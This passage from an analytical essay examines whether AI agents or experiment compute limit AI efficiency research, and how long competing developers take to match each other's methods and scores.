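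| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Efficiency research, with no clear role for agents | – | Each company, in its own experiments or trials |
| SpaceXAI | – | – | – |
| CoreWeave | – | – | – |

On this evidence, at least four large buyers, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, have agents doing efficiency research on code for their own clusters. The evidence is direct for Google and Meta. For Anthropic and OpenAI it is partly inference, since neither has published how much computing its agents have saved. But both companies give agents so much of their research that it would be very odd if they excluded computing, their largest expense. ByteDance is probably a fifth.

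The true number is probably higher. The companies with the most valuable results have the most reason to keep them secret, and Anthropic's redactions show how much can be hidden from the public. Companies also publish for reasons mostly unrelated to how much research they do. Google sells AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, and Anthropic released some of its coding figures within days of filing to go public. A buyer with nothing to sell to AI researchers and no plans to go public could run a large programme without disclosing it.

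A lack of published savings is stronger evidence that a small buyer isn't automating this research than that a large one isn't. A company that spends $200 million a year on its cluster may well have decided to wait and copy what others find. Amazon and Microsoft spend far more than the level at which research pays for itself, and both can rent capable agents even if their own models are weaker, so in their case the evidence is only weak.

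## Whether AI labour or experiments limit the research

Any large buyer can rent capable agents, but the agents still need chips to test their ideas. If AI labour can substitute for experiments, for instance by working out which ones to skip, a buyer with a small cluster can catch up with the leaders by renting agents. People who expect cheap agents to let every large buyer do its own research are mostly assuming this. If AI labour can't substitute for experiments, research goes only as fast as the experiments, and each new large cluster gives its owner research capacity that agents can't replace. People who expect the companies with the most chips to pull ahead are assuming that experiments are the limit.

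### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which companies change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Cars and drivers at a taxi firm have an elasticity near zero, because a second driver in the same car adds nothing. Gas and electric heaters have a high elasticity, because either will warm the room.

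Suppose research has two inputs, experiment compute K and labour L, where labour means people and agents together. A standard formula for research effort is

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, effort is the square root of K × L. Company A starts with one unit of each input. Company B has the same labour but a tenth of the experiment compute. Cheaper agents then give both companies a hundred times as much labour, while their experiment compute stays the same.

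| σ | B's effort as a share of A's, before | B's effort as a share of A's, after | Increase in A's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | none |
| 0.71 | 24% | 12% | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 46% | 93% | 35 times |

When σ is above 1, cheap labour nearly closes the gap, even though A has just as many agents as B. When σ is below 1, both companies run short of experiments, and the gap widens towards the tenfold difference in chips. B could also try to win by renting more agents than A. If σ is 2.58, B could match A's original effort with two and a half times A's original labour, but if σ is 0.71, no number of agents would raise B's effort much above half of A's original level.

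The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that the same value in AI research would cap software progress at about six times today's speed, however many agents a company had. But nobody has shown that the manufacturing estimate applies to AI research.

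### What companies' spending reveals

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

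Measuring experiments in raw compute gives an estimate of σ = 2.58. This implies that companies use about 28% more computing per employee when wages rise 10% relative to the price of computing.

But if researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the company's biggest, each test needs more compute as the biggest model grows. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted "frontier experiments", meaning research compute divided by training compute. By this measure, the cost of an experiment has risen faster than wages, and σ came out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the measure, then, the same 27 observations suggest either that agents could bring B almost level with A or that they couldn't help B at all.

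The data can't show whether AI labour or experiments limit the research, mainly because nobody outside the companies knew how much computing they used for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. An incorrect ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. But assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the model has to estimate the effect of an input that doesn't vary. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be "badly wrong". A later estimate by Epoch AI also makes the ratio look doubtful, since it implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for other research as for final training runs in 2024.

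The raw-compute estimate uses better data, but it has problems too. If it were right, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, this estimate fell to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. Their data also end in 2024, so they reflect how companies traded off compute against human researchers, who are far more expensive than agents.

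### How bottlenecks weaken the loop

Whitfill and Wu are also among the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which describes the evidence on σ as inconclusive. The nine ask instead how much research effort increases when AI becomes slightly more capable. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or chips. It happens if

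(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceleration then requires each extra point on the index to raise research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

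The true figure seems to be lower. Claude gained 16 points between early 2025 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that report, but even if it were accurate, the gain would be only about 9% per point, and the product of the three terms would be about 0.6. They expect the product to rise as AI improves, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

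Experiments and other bottlenecks affect the result through the middle term. If a company spends its money well, an input's share of the budget shows how much an extra 1% of that input would add. The middle term is then γ × S, where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers and γ compares the benefit of better agents with that of more agents. Rough estimates of γ are 0.15 to 0.3, so AI researchers would have to take up at least half of research spending to reach the threshold. If labour can't replace experiments, S will tend to fall as AI labour gets cheaper, because companies will spend a growing share of their budgets on experiments.

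OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Agents may be replacing some experiments, but they could just as well be replacing people, or the share may have started near zero. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of any developer's research spending goes on running AI.

An acceleration could also be brief. If agents can improve only chip code, and that code already uses half of what the chip can do, they can at most double the code's speed. Other parts of the research would then limit progress.

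Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, though using agents as the labour would cut the cost. It would be even cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Whitfill and Cunningham, two members of that group of nine, write in a note for METR that they don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming.

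### What researchers expected in 2024

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that Forethought held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Forethought asked them to imagine a more extreme case, in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much labour, while computing kept growing at its usual rate.

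The researchers guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. In the two-input formula, that corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so they expected experiments to hold agents back. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit, and one said there was already a queue.

Five researchers whom Forethought found through its own contacts disagreed about how much more agents could learn from each experiment. One thought people already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought a few experiments are worth far more than all the rest, so an agent with better judgement might gain a lot. The five expected the biggest gains in small experiments, which often take longer to code than to run. Forethought thinks the group best represents researchers who expect fast progress.

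### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun tests agents on experiments that need little compute. Contestants compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

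Most of the 31-fold gain came from fairly simple changes, such as adopting a new code library. Ideas that contestants took directly from elsewhere sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by a factor of 3, and inventions by a factor of 1.6. One of the inventions was Muon, the training method that Moonshot later scaled up, so experiments that use little compute can sometimes find methods that work in very large models.

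The official history credits AI agents with four of the records, each shared with a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, though it found them similar to recent human records. One agent found that a setting in the training code had had no effect for months, which no contestant had noticed. METR couldn't tell how much human guidance the agents had, how much compute they used or how many attempts failed before each success.

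In July, METR (2026) compared the costs of people and agents. Based mainly on interviews with two leading contestants, it estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did, but they were better value than people only on budgets of up to about $3,000, which buys an improvement of little more than 1%. Even with training runs this short, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. Part of that was waste, because the agents always had 32 chips available and probably ran more tests than they needed. METR thinks reducing the waste would save money but probably wouldn't lead to bigger improvements.

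Newer models have done better. The AI company Prime Intellect works on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 needed about 14,000 chip-hours to reach 2,930 steps. In August the company tested 18 models without internet access, starting from 3,290 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in under nine days on eight chips, or about 1,700 chip-hours, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record of 2,600.

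The comparison is loose, because the May total covers many sessions by two agents and the August figure covers a single run. Fable 5 may also have learned about more of the winning methods in training. But Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* also compares models after equal numbers of experiments, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 still lead. The models had similar ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after one bad run, while stronger ones repeated borderline tests and later went back to ideas that had failed. Better AI labour therefore replaced some experiments, though no model invented a fundamentally new method.

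### Getting more out of each experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of substitution more directly. AI models and human experts worked on eight research problems, such as choosing training data. Each decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the results. Each could use one chip for up to 40 hours. If the best human attempt needed 20 chip-hours to reach a given score and a model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier would be 2.

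Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the human experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the final results, regardless of compute used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are improving faster at matching an expert with less compute than at surpassing the expert's results.

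Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback and be easy to check, which probably favours AI. The multiplier applies to experiments run one after another. A multiplier of 2 means the model reaches the same result in half the time on the same chip, not that it could do so with half as many chips.

Agents with good judgement can still waste chip time. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026), in *ComputeWise*, asked Opus 5.5 which of nine new training methods a company should adopt. It was clear within half an hour that eight couldn't meet the requirements, but Opus completed all 50 possible training runs. It gave the right answer after 19 hours, compared with four hours for a careful schedule. The AI labour cost about $2 and the chips about $520.

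Across nine tasks, only 52% of the chip time eight models used went to work the answer needed. Telling them to keep the chips busy made them run more unnecessary experiments. Having the agent first plan which early results would make later runs pointless, and having ordinary software stop those runs, removed over 80% of the extra time. Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which agents waste a lot, so the saving in everyday research is probably smaller.

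### When judgement is the limit

All these tests give the agent a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no such score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Opus 4.8, then had researchers who had written those papers grade what the agent wrote, a method they call shadow evaluation. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data.

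Each agent had six days, $3,000 for AI use and further credits for chips. The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One abandoned its last original approach with 110 hours left, and neither spent half of its budget for AI use. More chips would probably not have helped, because the graders objected mainly to which experiments the agents chose and what they concluded from them.

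Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways to Opus 4.8 on one of the questions, but newer models have replaced both. Opus 5.5's results on TasteVal suggest that models' judgement about experiments has improved since then, but nobody has repeated the shadow evaluation with current models.

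### A buyer with a tenth of the chips

If B rents Opus 5.5 while A relies on human experts to choose experiments, B's 10 units of computing might do the work of 23. But A can rent the same agent or build a better one, and the software that stopped unnecessary runs is free for both. If both use the same tools equally well, A's chips still do ten times as much experimental work as B's.

B's disadvantage is smallest when experiments are small. Fable 5's speedrun would cost around $11,000 at the chip prices Pakhomov and colleagues used, which any large buyer can afford. A small experiment also finishes as quickly on B's chips as on A's. A can run ten times as many at once, but the returns to parallel work diminish. Renting agents could therefore bring B close to parity with A on chip code and other work that a program can score within minutes.

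A large test, however, would have taken up B's whole cluster for two months in the earlier example. If better planning halved the compute needed, B could run the test in one month but would still have to stop everything else. A could run five such tests at a time with half its cluster. Savings like this can bring an experiment within B's reach without reducing A's lead in how many experiments it can run.

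Renting also works only if A sells access to its best agent. If A keeps a model to itself for three months and the TasteVal trend continues, that model would make each hour of experiments about twice as productive as the best model B can rent would. The tenfold gap in experiment compute would then be equivalent to a twentyfold one.

A company that has just bought a very large cluster is in a better position than B, even if its own models are weak, because it can rent most of the AI labour it needs as long as suppliers are willing to sell it. In research that needs large experiments, it is likely to become a serious rival sooner than a company with excellent agents but few chips.

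## How far apart companies are and how long leads last

A company with a new cluster can rent AI labour, but it also needs the methods its rivals already use. It will start nearly level with them if developers share most efficiency gains, but if they keep their best methods secret for years, it will get much less out of the same chips than an established developer would.

### Shared gains and private ones

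The most direct attempt to measure both comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

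Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. The left side is the score in log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. The term δ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it measures progress that developers share. The term ν is the same for all models from one developer. It measures that developer's private advantage, which may come from better data or engineering as well as secret methods. The term ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

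Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. With that number, any other effect can be converted into the amount of extra compute that would have done the same job:

equivalent compute = 10^(effect / 0.79)

For the same compute and developer, models from the study's third period score 0.69 higher than those from the first. Shared progress over a little more than a year and a half therefore had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute.

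The differences between developers are larger. Microsoft and Nvidia got about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Efficiency also varies within a major developer, whose model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as its model at the 10th, after adjusting for compute and release date. Some of that spread is deliberate, since a developer may tune one model for tests like this and another for something else.

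Mertens and colleagues also split up two kinds of improvement, with all changes in log-odds:

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest major-developer model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's private advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first column, extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. In the second column, performance hardly changed but the compute needed fell about 50-fold, and private advantages contributed about as much to that fall as shared progress did. If this is right, a company needs many chips to build the best model, and good methods, many of them private, to build an adequate one with little compute.

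### How solid the frontier result is

The first column compares only two models, and neither is a good choice. Llama 2 70B had the highest score in the early part of the sample, but OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes Llama 2 as the first open model to approach the frontier. Part of the apparent 5,000-fold growth in compute therefore comes from comparing a follower's model with a leader's.

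The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also almost certainly too high. OpenAI never published one, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) quotes Josh You of Epoch AI as saying that a run of 10^27 would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. At that rate, the estimate implies at least 800,000 GPUs for GPT-4.5. If the true figure was a tenth of the estimate, compute contributed 2.1 of the 2.5 points instead of 2.9, which would still make it the largest factor. GPT-4.5's low score as an individual model would mostly disappear, because overestimating a model's compute makes it look inefficient.

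Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from this source, and still found that compute contributed most at the frontier. But the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, which they list at 10^25.8 operations. That figure matches a count using all 671 billion of the model's parameters. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion for each word, so its training took about 10^24.5 operations, 18 times fewer. With the lower figure and the same value of β, compute explains only about a quarter of the improvement since Llama 2. DeepSeek would also look much more efficient than the study's estimate of 2.3.

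The 61-fold advantage needs the opposite correction. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model at the end of the table's second column, by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The study counts only the compute for that training. Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from text that stronger models had written. Both companies were skilled at making small models, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to make the larger ones.

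The estimate of shared progress isn't robust either. Most of the 809 models are variants of other people's work, and 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data come from 211 base models. Among the 122 models from major developers, shared progress was equivalent to only about 2.2 times as much compute, which isn't statistically distinguishable from no progress. In the full sample, all of the 7.5-fold gain came by the end of the middle period, in June 2024. Developers may have shared less after that, but the pattern could easily be noise because there are only three periods and the data are so mixed.

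On a mathematics test, the shared gain was 11-fold and the spread between individual models was 186-fold, so the numbers depend on the task. The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't cover the compute these models use while answering. When they are included, compute accounts for less of the progress at the frontier but remains the largest factor.

Even with perfect data, the regression could not show how fast a private gain spreads, because it gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period. Suppose a company discovers a method that doubles its efficiency. The regression would count the gain as shared progress if rivals copied it within a month, and as a private advantage if they never did. But it can give the same estimate for a big lead that lasted nine months and a small one that lasted two years.

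### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set records.

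A LessWrong user notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the total includes training after the initial phase. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from hardware and prices, had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the initial training of the Opus 4 series. Nesov now thinks Anthropic used about half as much hardware as that guess assumed. Nesov also points out that "most" doesn't rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26.

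If the data overstate a developer's compute threefold, its scores look low for that compute, so the regression fits a lower ν and the developer appears a third as efficient as it really is. The study's coefficient for Anthropic implies that it got about 8.7 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and correcting a threefold overestimate would raise that to 26. (The uncertainty is so large that even 8.7 can't be statistically distinguished from 1.) Errors in 16 of the 809 models barely affect β, but they greatly affect the frontier comparison because one of the 16 makes up half of it.

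Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out during the study's period and in the same month as GPT-4.5, shows the problem. According to a writer quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic said that it was not a 10^26-operation model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It scored 140 on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, and GPT-4.5 scored 137. If the study's compute figure for GPT-4.5 were right, Claude would have matched it with less than a fortieth of the compute. Even if GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of that figure, Claude would have used less than a quarter as much compute.

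Much of the difference came from what developers do after pre-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The loss figures are OpenAI's log-perplexity, so lower is better:

| | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

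OpenAI gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no improvement in pre-training. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 likewise had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Some of these gains took extra compute after pre-training, but a study without reasoning models would still miss this kind of progress.

The two accounts can both be right because they cover different periods. Bigger training runs may have driven progress up to early 2025, and better methods since then. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that pre-training itself has started to improve again. OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but fell a long way by GPT-6.2. The same post quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the current acceleration.

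A company with small training runs may still need many chips to lead, because it also needs chips to find efficient training methods. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic stressed in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that computing remains an important basis for AI research. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data. If that belief is correct, Anthropic has an advantage in methods that its rivals have not yet copied.

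### How long followers take

It's easier to measure how long rivals take to match a leading model's score. Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days after the first public closed model with an equal or higher score each open-weight model became available. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

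Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released it on 4 November. The lag then grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the lag measured on any given date depends partly on when models are released. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and DeepSeek's R1 130 days.

Amazon is one of the world's biggest buyers of computing clusters, yet its model was further behind than Moonshot's. Amazon may use only a small part of its computing power to train models, since it rents so much of it to customers. Even so, owning clusters isn't enough for a company to catch up.

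Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, a gap of about eight points on its Capabilities Index. It had earlier estimated three months and seven points. The lag is longer on some tests, and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that result compares Z.ai's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5.

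Followers also appear closer to leaders on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public tests, but eight to ten months on eight private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions can end up in the training data. If this raises followers' scores more than leaders', public tests understate the lag.

yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* plots the open-weight models that beat all earlier ones and finds the largest lag, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek released R1, built by training V3 to reason. R1 was a little over four months behind by Raschka's measure. The two analyses use different indexes, but this one new training method seems to have removed about half of the lag without a new round of pre-training. By June 2026 the lag in yaroslavvb's data had fallen to between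 2 and 3.5 months.

The lag may now be growing again. Tom's Hardware reports estimates that Chinese developers are up to nine months behind. The United States has made it harder for them to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and leading American companies have become better at stopping distillation of their models. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to chips. If the lag lengthens for these reasons, that will be evidence that followers had depended on chips and on other companies' models, not that methods have stopped spreading.

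### Leads at the top

The leading companies overtake each other much faster. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October 2026, when only selected customers could use it. By 17 November, less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon ranked third soon afterwards.

Even the ranking of companies depends on how much computing their models use to answer. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi notes that Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting, but that the top models tie at 62 points at the next setting down. On most of the charts that OpenAI published with its new models, they reached a given score at far lower cost than Anthropic's did. OpenAI chose those charts, but a company could well lead in efficiency while ranking second. For a buyer looking to save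 money, the cost of a given score matters more than rank.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, offer an explanation for why developers cluster near the top. In their model, each developer divides its investment among several abilities, such as coding and mathematics, and tries to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible for the money. If returns diminish, a developer that is behind can make the same improvement as the leader with less additional investment. In one of their examples, ability grows with log(1 + x), where x is the amount invested. A developer that has invested 1 unit needs 2 more to improve by log 2, whereas one that has invested 7 needs 8 more.

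Their data from LM Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, are consistent with this. Developers improved most in the categories where they were behind while keeping their particular strengths, and the group near the top grew. Some of the apparent catching up may be an artefact, because a score that is too low by chance will usually rise when it is measured again. The votes also don't show whether a developer caught up by copying a rival's method, finding its own or spending more.

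### Why a lag in scores isn't a lag in methods

The earlier formula for deciding whether to do research or wait uses L, the time until a rival's method arrives. The best open-weight models are three or four months behind, but that may be a poor estimate of L because it measures a lag in scores, which can be much longer or shorter than the lag in methods.

As with o1, public comparisons measure a lead from the model's release, which can come months after the company has the model. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." If a rival had matched Mythos three months after its release, the true lag would have been seven months. METR's evidence on unreleased models suggests that such delays matter at Anthropic,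 and OpenAI's chart of pre-training progress includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. Open-weight developers have less reason to hold models back, so their true lag is probably longer than the public one. Among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the public lag could be too long or too short, because all three may have better models they haven't released.

Differences in compute also affect scores. Suppose methods improve sixfold a year and the leader's training budget grows fourfold, so its effective compute grows 24-fold a year. The leader then has about 2.2 times (24^(1/4)) the effective compute of a follower three months behind. If the follower trained with only a fifth of the leader's chips, its methods must be about 2.3 times better than the leader's, even though its model is worse.

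If the follower also used distillation, and training on the leader's outputs helped as much as tripling its compute, its own methods are about 1.3 times worse than the leader's. A follower with the same three-month lag could therefore have better or worse methods than the leader, and nobody outside the companies has the figures to tell which.

Readers can't use the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have now published to work out when one company reached the other's level, because the companies measure loss on different text. The curves also don't show how much compute each model used. For a useful comparison, both companies would need to test their models on the same unseen text and publish the training compute, but that information would also help a rival judge how far behind it is.

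### The same lag, a bigger gap

Suppose, though, that a follower's methods really are three months behind. In the earlier example of companies A and B, a fixed lag cost more as progress sped up. In general, if the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, a follower that is L years behind needs

g^L

times as much compute as the leader for the same result. The table gives this factor for the two rates of progress estimated earlier, 2.8-fold and sixfold a year, and for a rate of 36-fold. The last is what the sixfold rate becomes if AI doubles the pace of research, because each year then brings two years' progress and 6 × 6 is 36.

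| Lag in methods | 2.8-fold a year | Sixfold a year | 36-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 9 months | 2.2 | 3.8 | 15 |

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a company three months behind the leader needs about 60% more computing to get the same results. If efficiency improves 36-fold a year, the same three-month lag means it needs about 140% more. To keep the difference at 60%, the company would have to cut its lag to six weeks.

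Something similar has already happened to capabilities. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Four months of progress is therefore 2 points at the slower rate and nearly 5 at the faster one. The gaps Epoch AI has measured are larger, at 7 or 8 points, so the trend converts months into points only roughly.

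Just to stay three months behind a leader whose pace has doubled, a company has to double its own pace. It can do that with its own agents and chips or by learning more from the leader, and the length of the lag doesn't indicate which.

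## How findings leave a company and what keeps them in

A follower can learn from the leader by reading what it publishes, hiring its staff, studying its products, using the same suppliers, training on its models' answers or stealing its files. Some of these give the follower a method that saves compute, while others give it only some of the leader's abilities or the knowledge that a method exists.

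### Papers and open-weight releases

When a developer publishes a method, every rival can read it the same day, often in enough detail to reproduce it. An open-weight release also gives rivals the finished model, whose files show its design but not its training data or the failed experiments.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a recent case. The Chinese news report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议：并非蒸馏复刻现有模型* (李, 2026) says the model uses a method called Attention Residuals to pass information between its layers. Moonshot had described the method in a technical report in March, so rivals could test it four months before K3 came out. Moonshot says that K3's design changes together made it scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. If that is right, the gain would be worth about six months at the sixfold yearly rate of progress.

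Findings spread by this route only if companies choose to publish them. The 2024 essay Situational Awareness noted that the leading developers had stopped publishing their advances, and predicted that their methods would diverge as a result. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its reviews and could delay important papers on generative AI by six months. At the sixfold rate, methods become 2.4 times as efficient in that time, so a paper may be out of date when it appears.

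Moonshot, by contrast, publishes its core techniques and will stay open, Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said in 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. A follower risks less by publishing, because the leaders may already have something as good. If followers publish and leaders don't, published findings will increasingly pass from followers to leaders.

### People who change jobs

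According to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), developers' technical secrets often fit in a few sentences and frequently move between companies in researchers' heads. Toner leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. A researcher who changes jobs also knows which ideas failed, information that papers seldom include, and can use it from the first day.

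Anthropic is the best-known case of findings leaving a company with its staff. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and several of them had worked on GPT-3 or on OpenAI's research into scaling laws. They didn't have to rediscover how to train a large language model, although they still had to raise money for chips.

How much employers can slow this route depends on where they are. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some staff in Britain to such agreements for up to a year while continuing to pay them. After a year at the sixfold rate, the methods a researcher last saw are a sixth as efficient as the newest ones.

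Californian employers must rely mainly on trade-secret law, which forbids people to take confidential information but lets them use their general skills. xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025 and OpenAI the following month, alleging that departing staff had taken xAI's secrets to OpenAI. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. An employer is much more likely to prove its case if someone copied files than if they remembered a finding that fits in a sentence.

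### Talk and clues in the product

Researchers can pass on a short idea without changing jobs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a workshop on how such knowledge escapes. Participants said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through a chat at a party. Conversation is the fastest route, but people can't pass on a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code that way.

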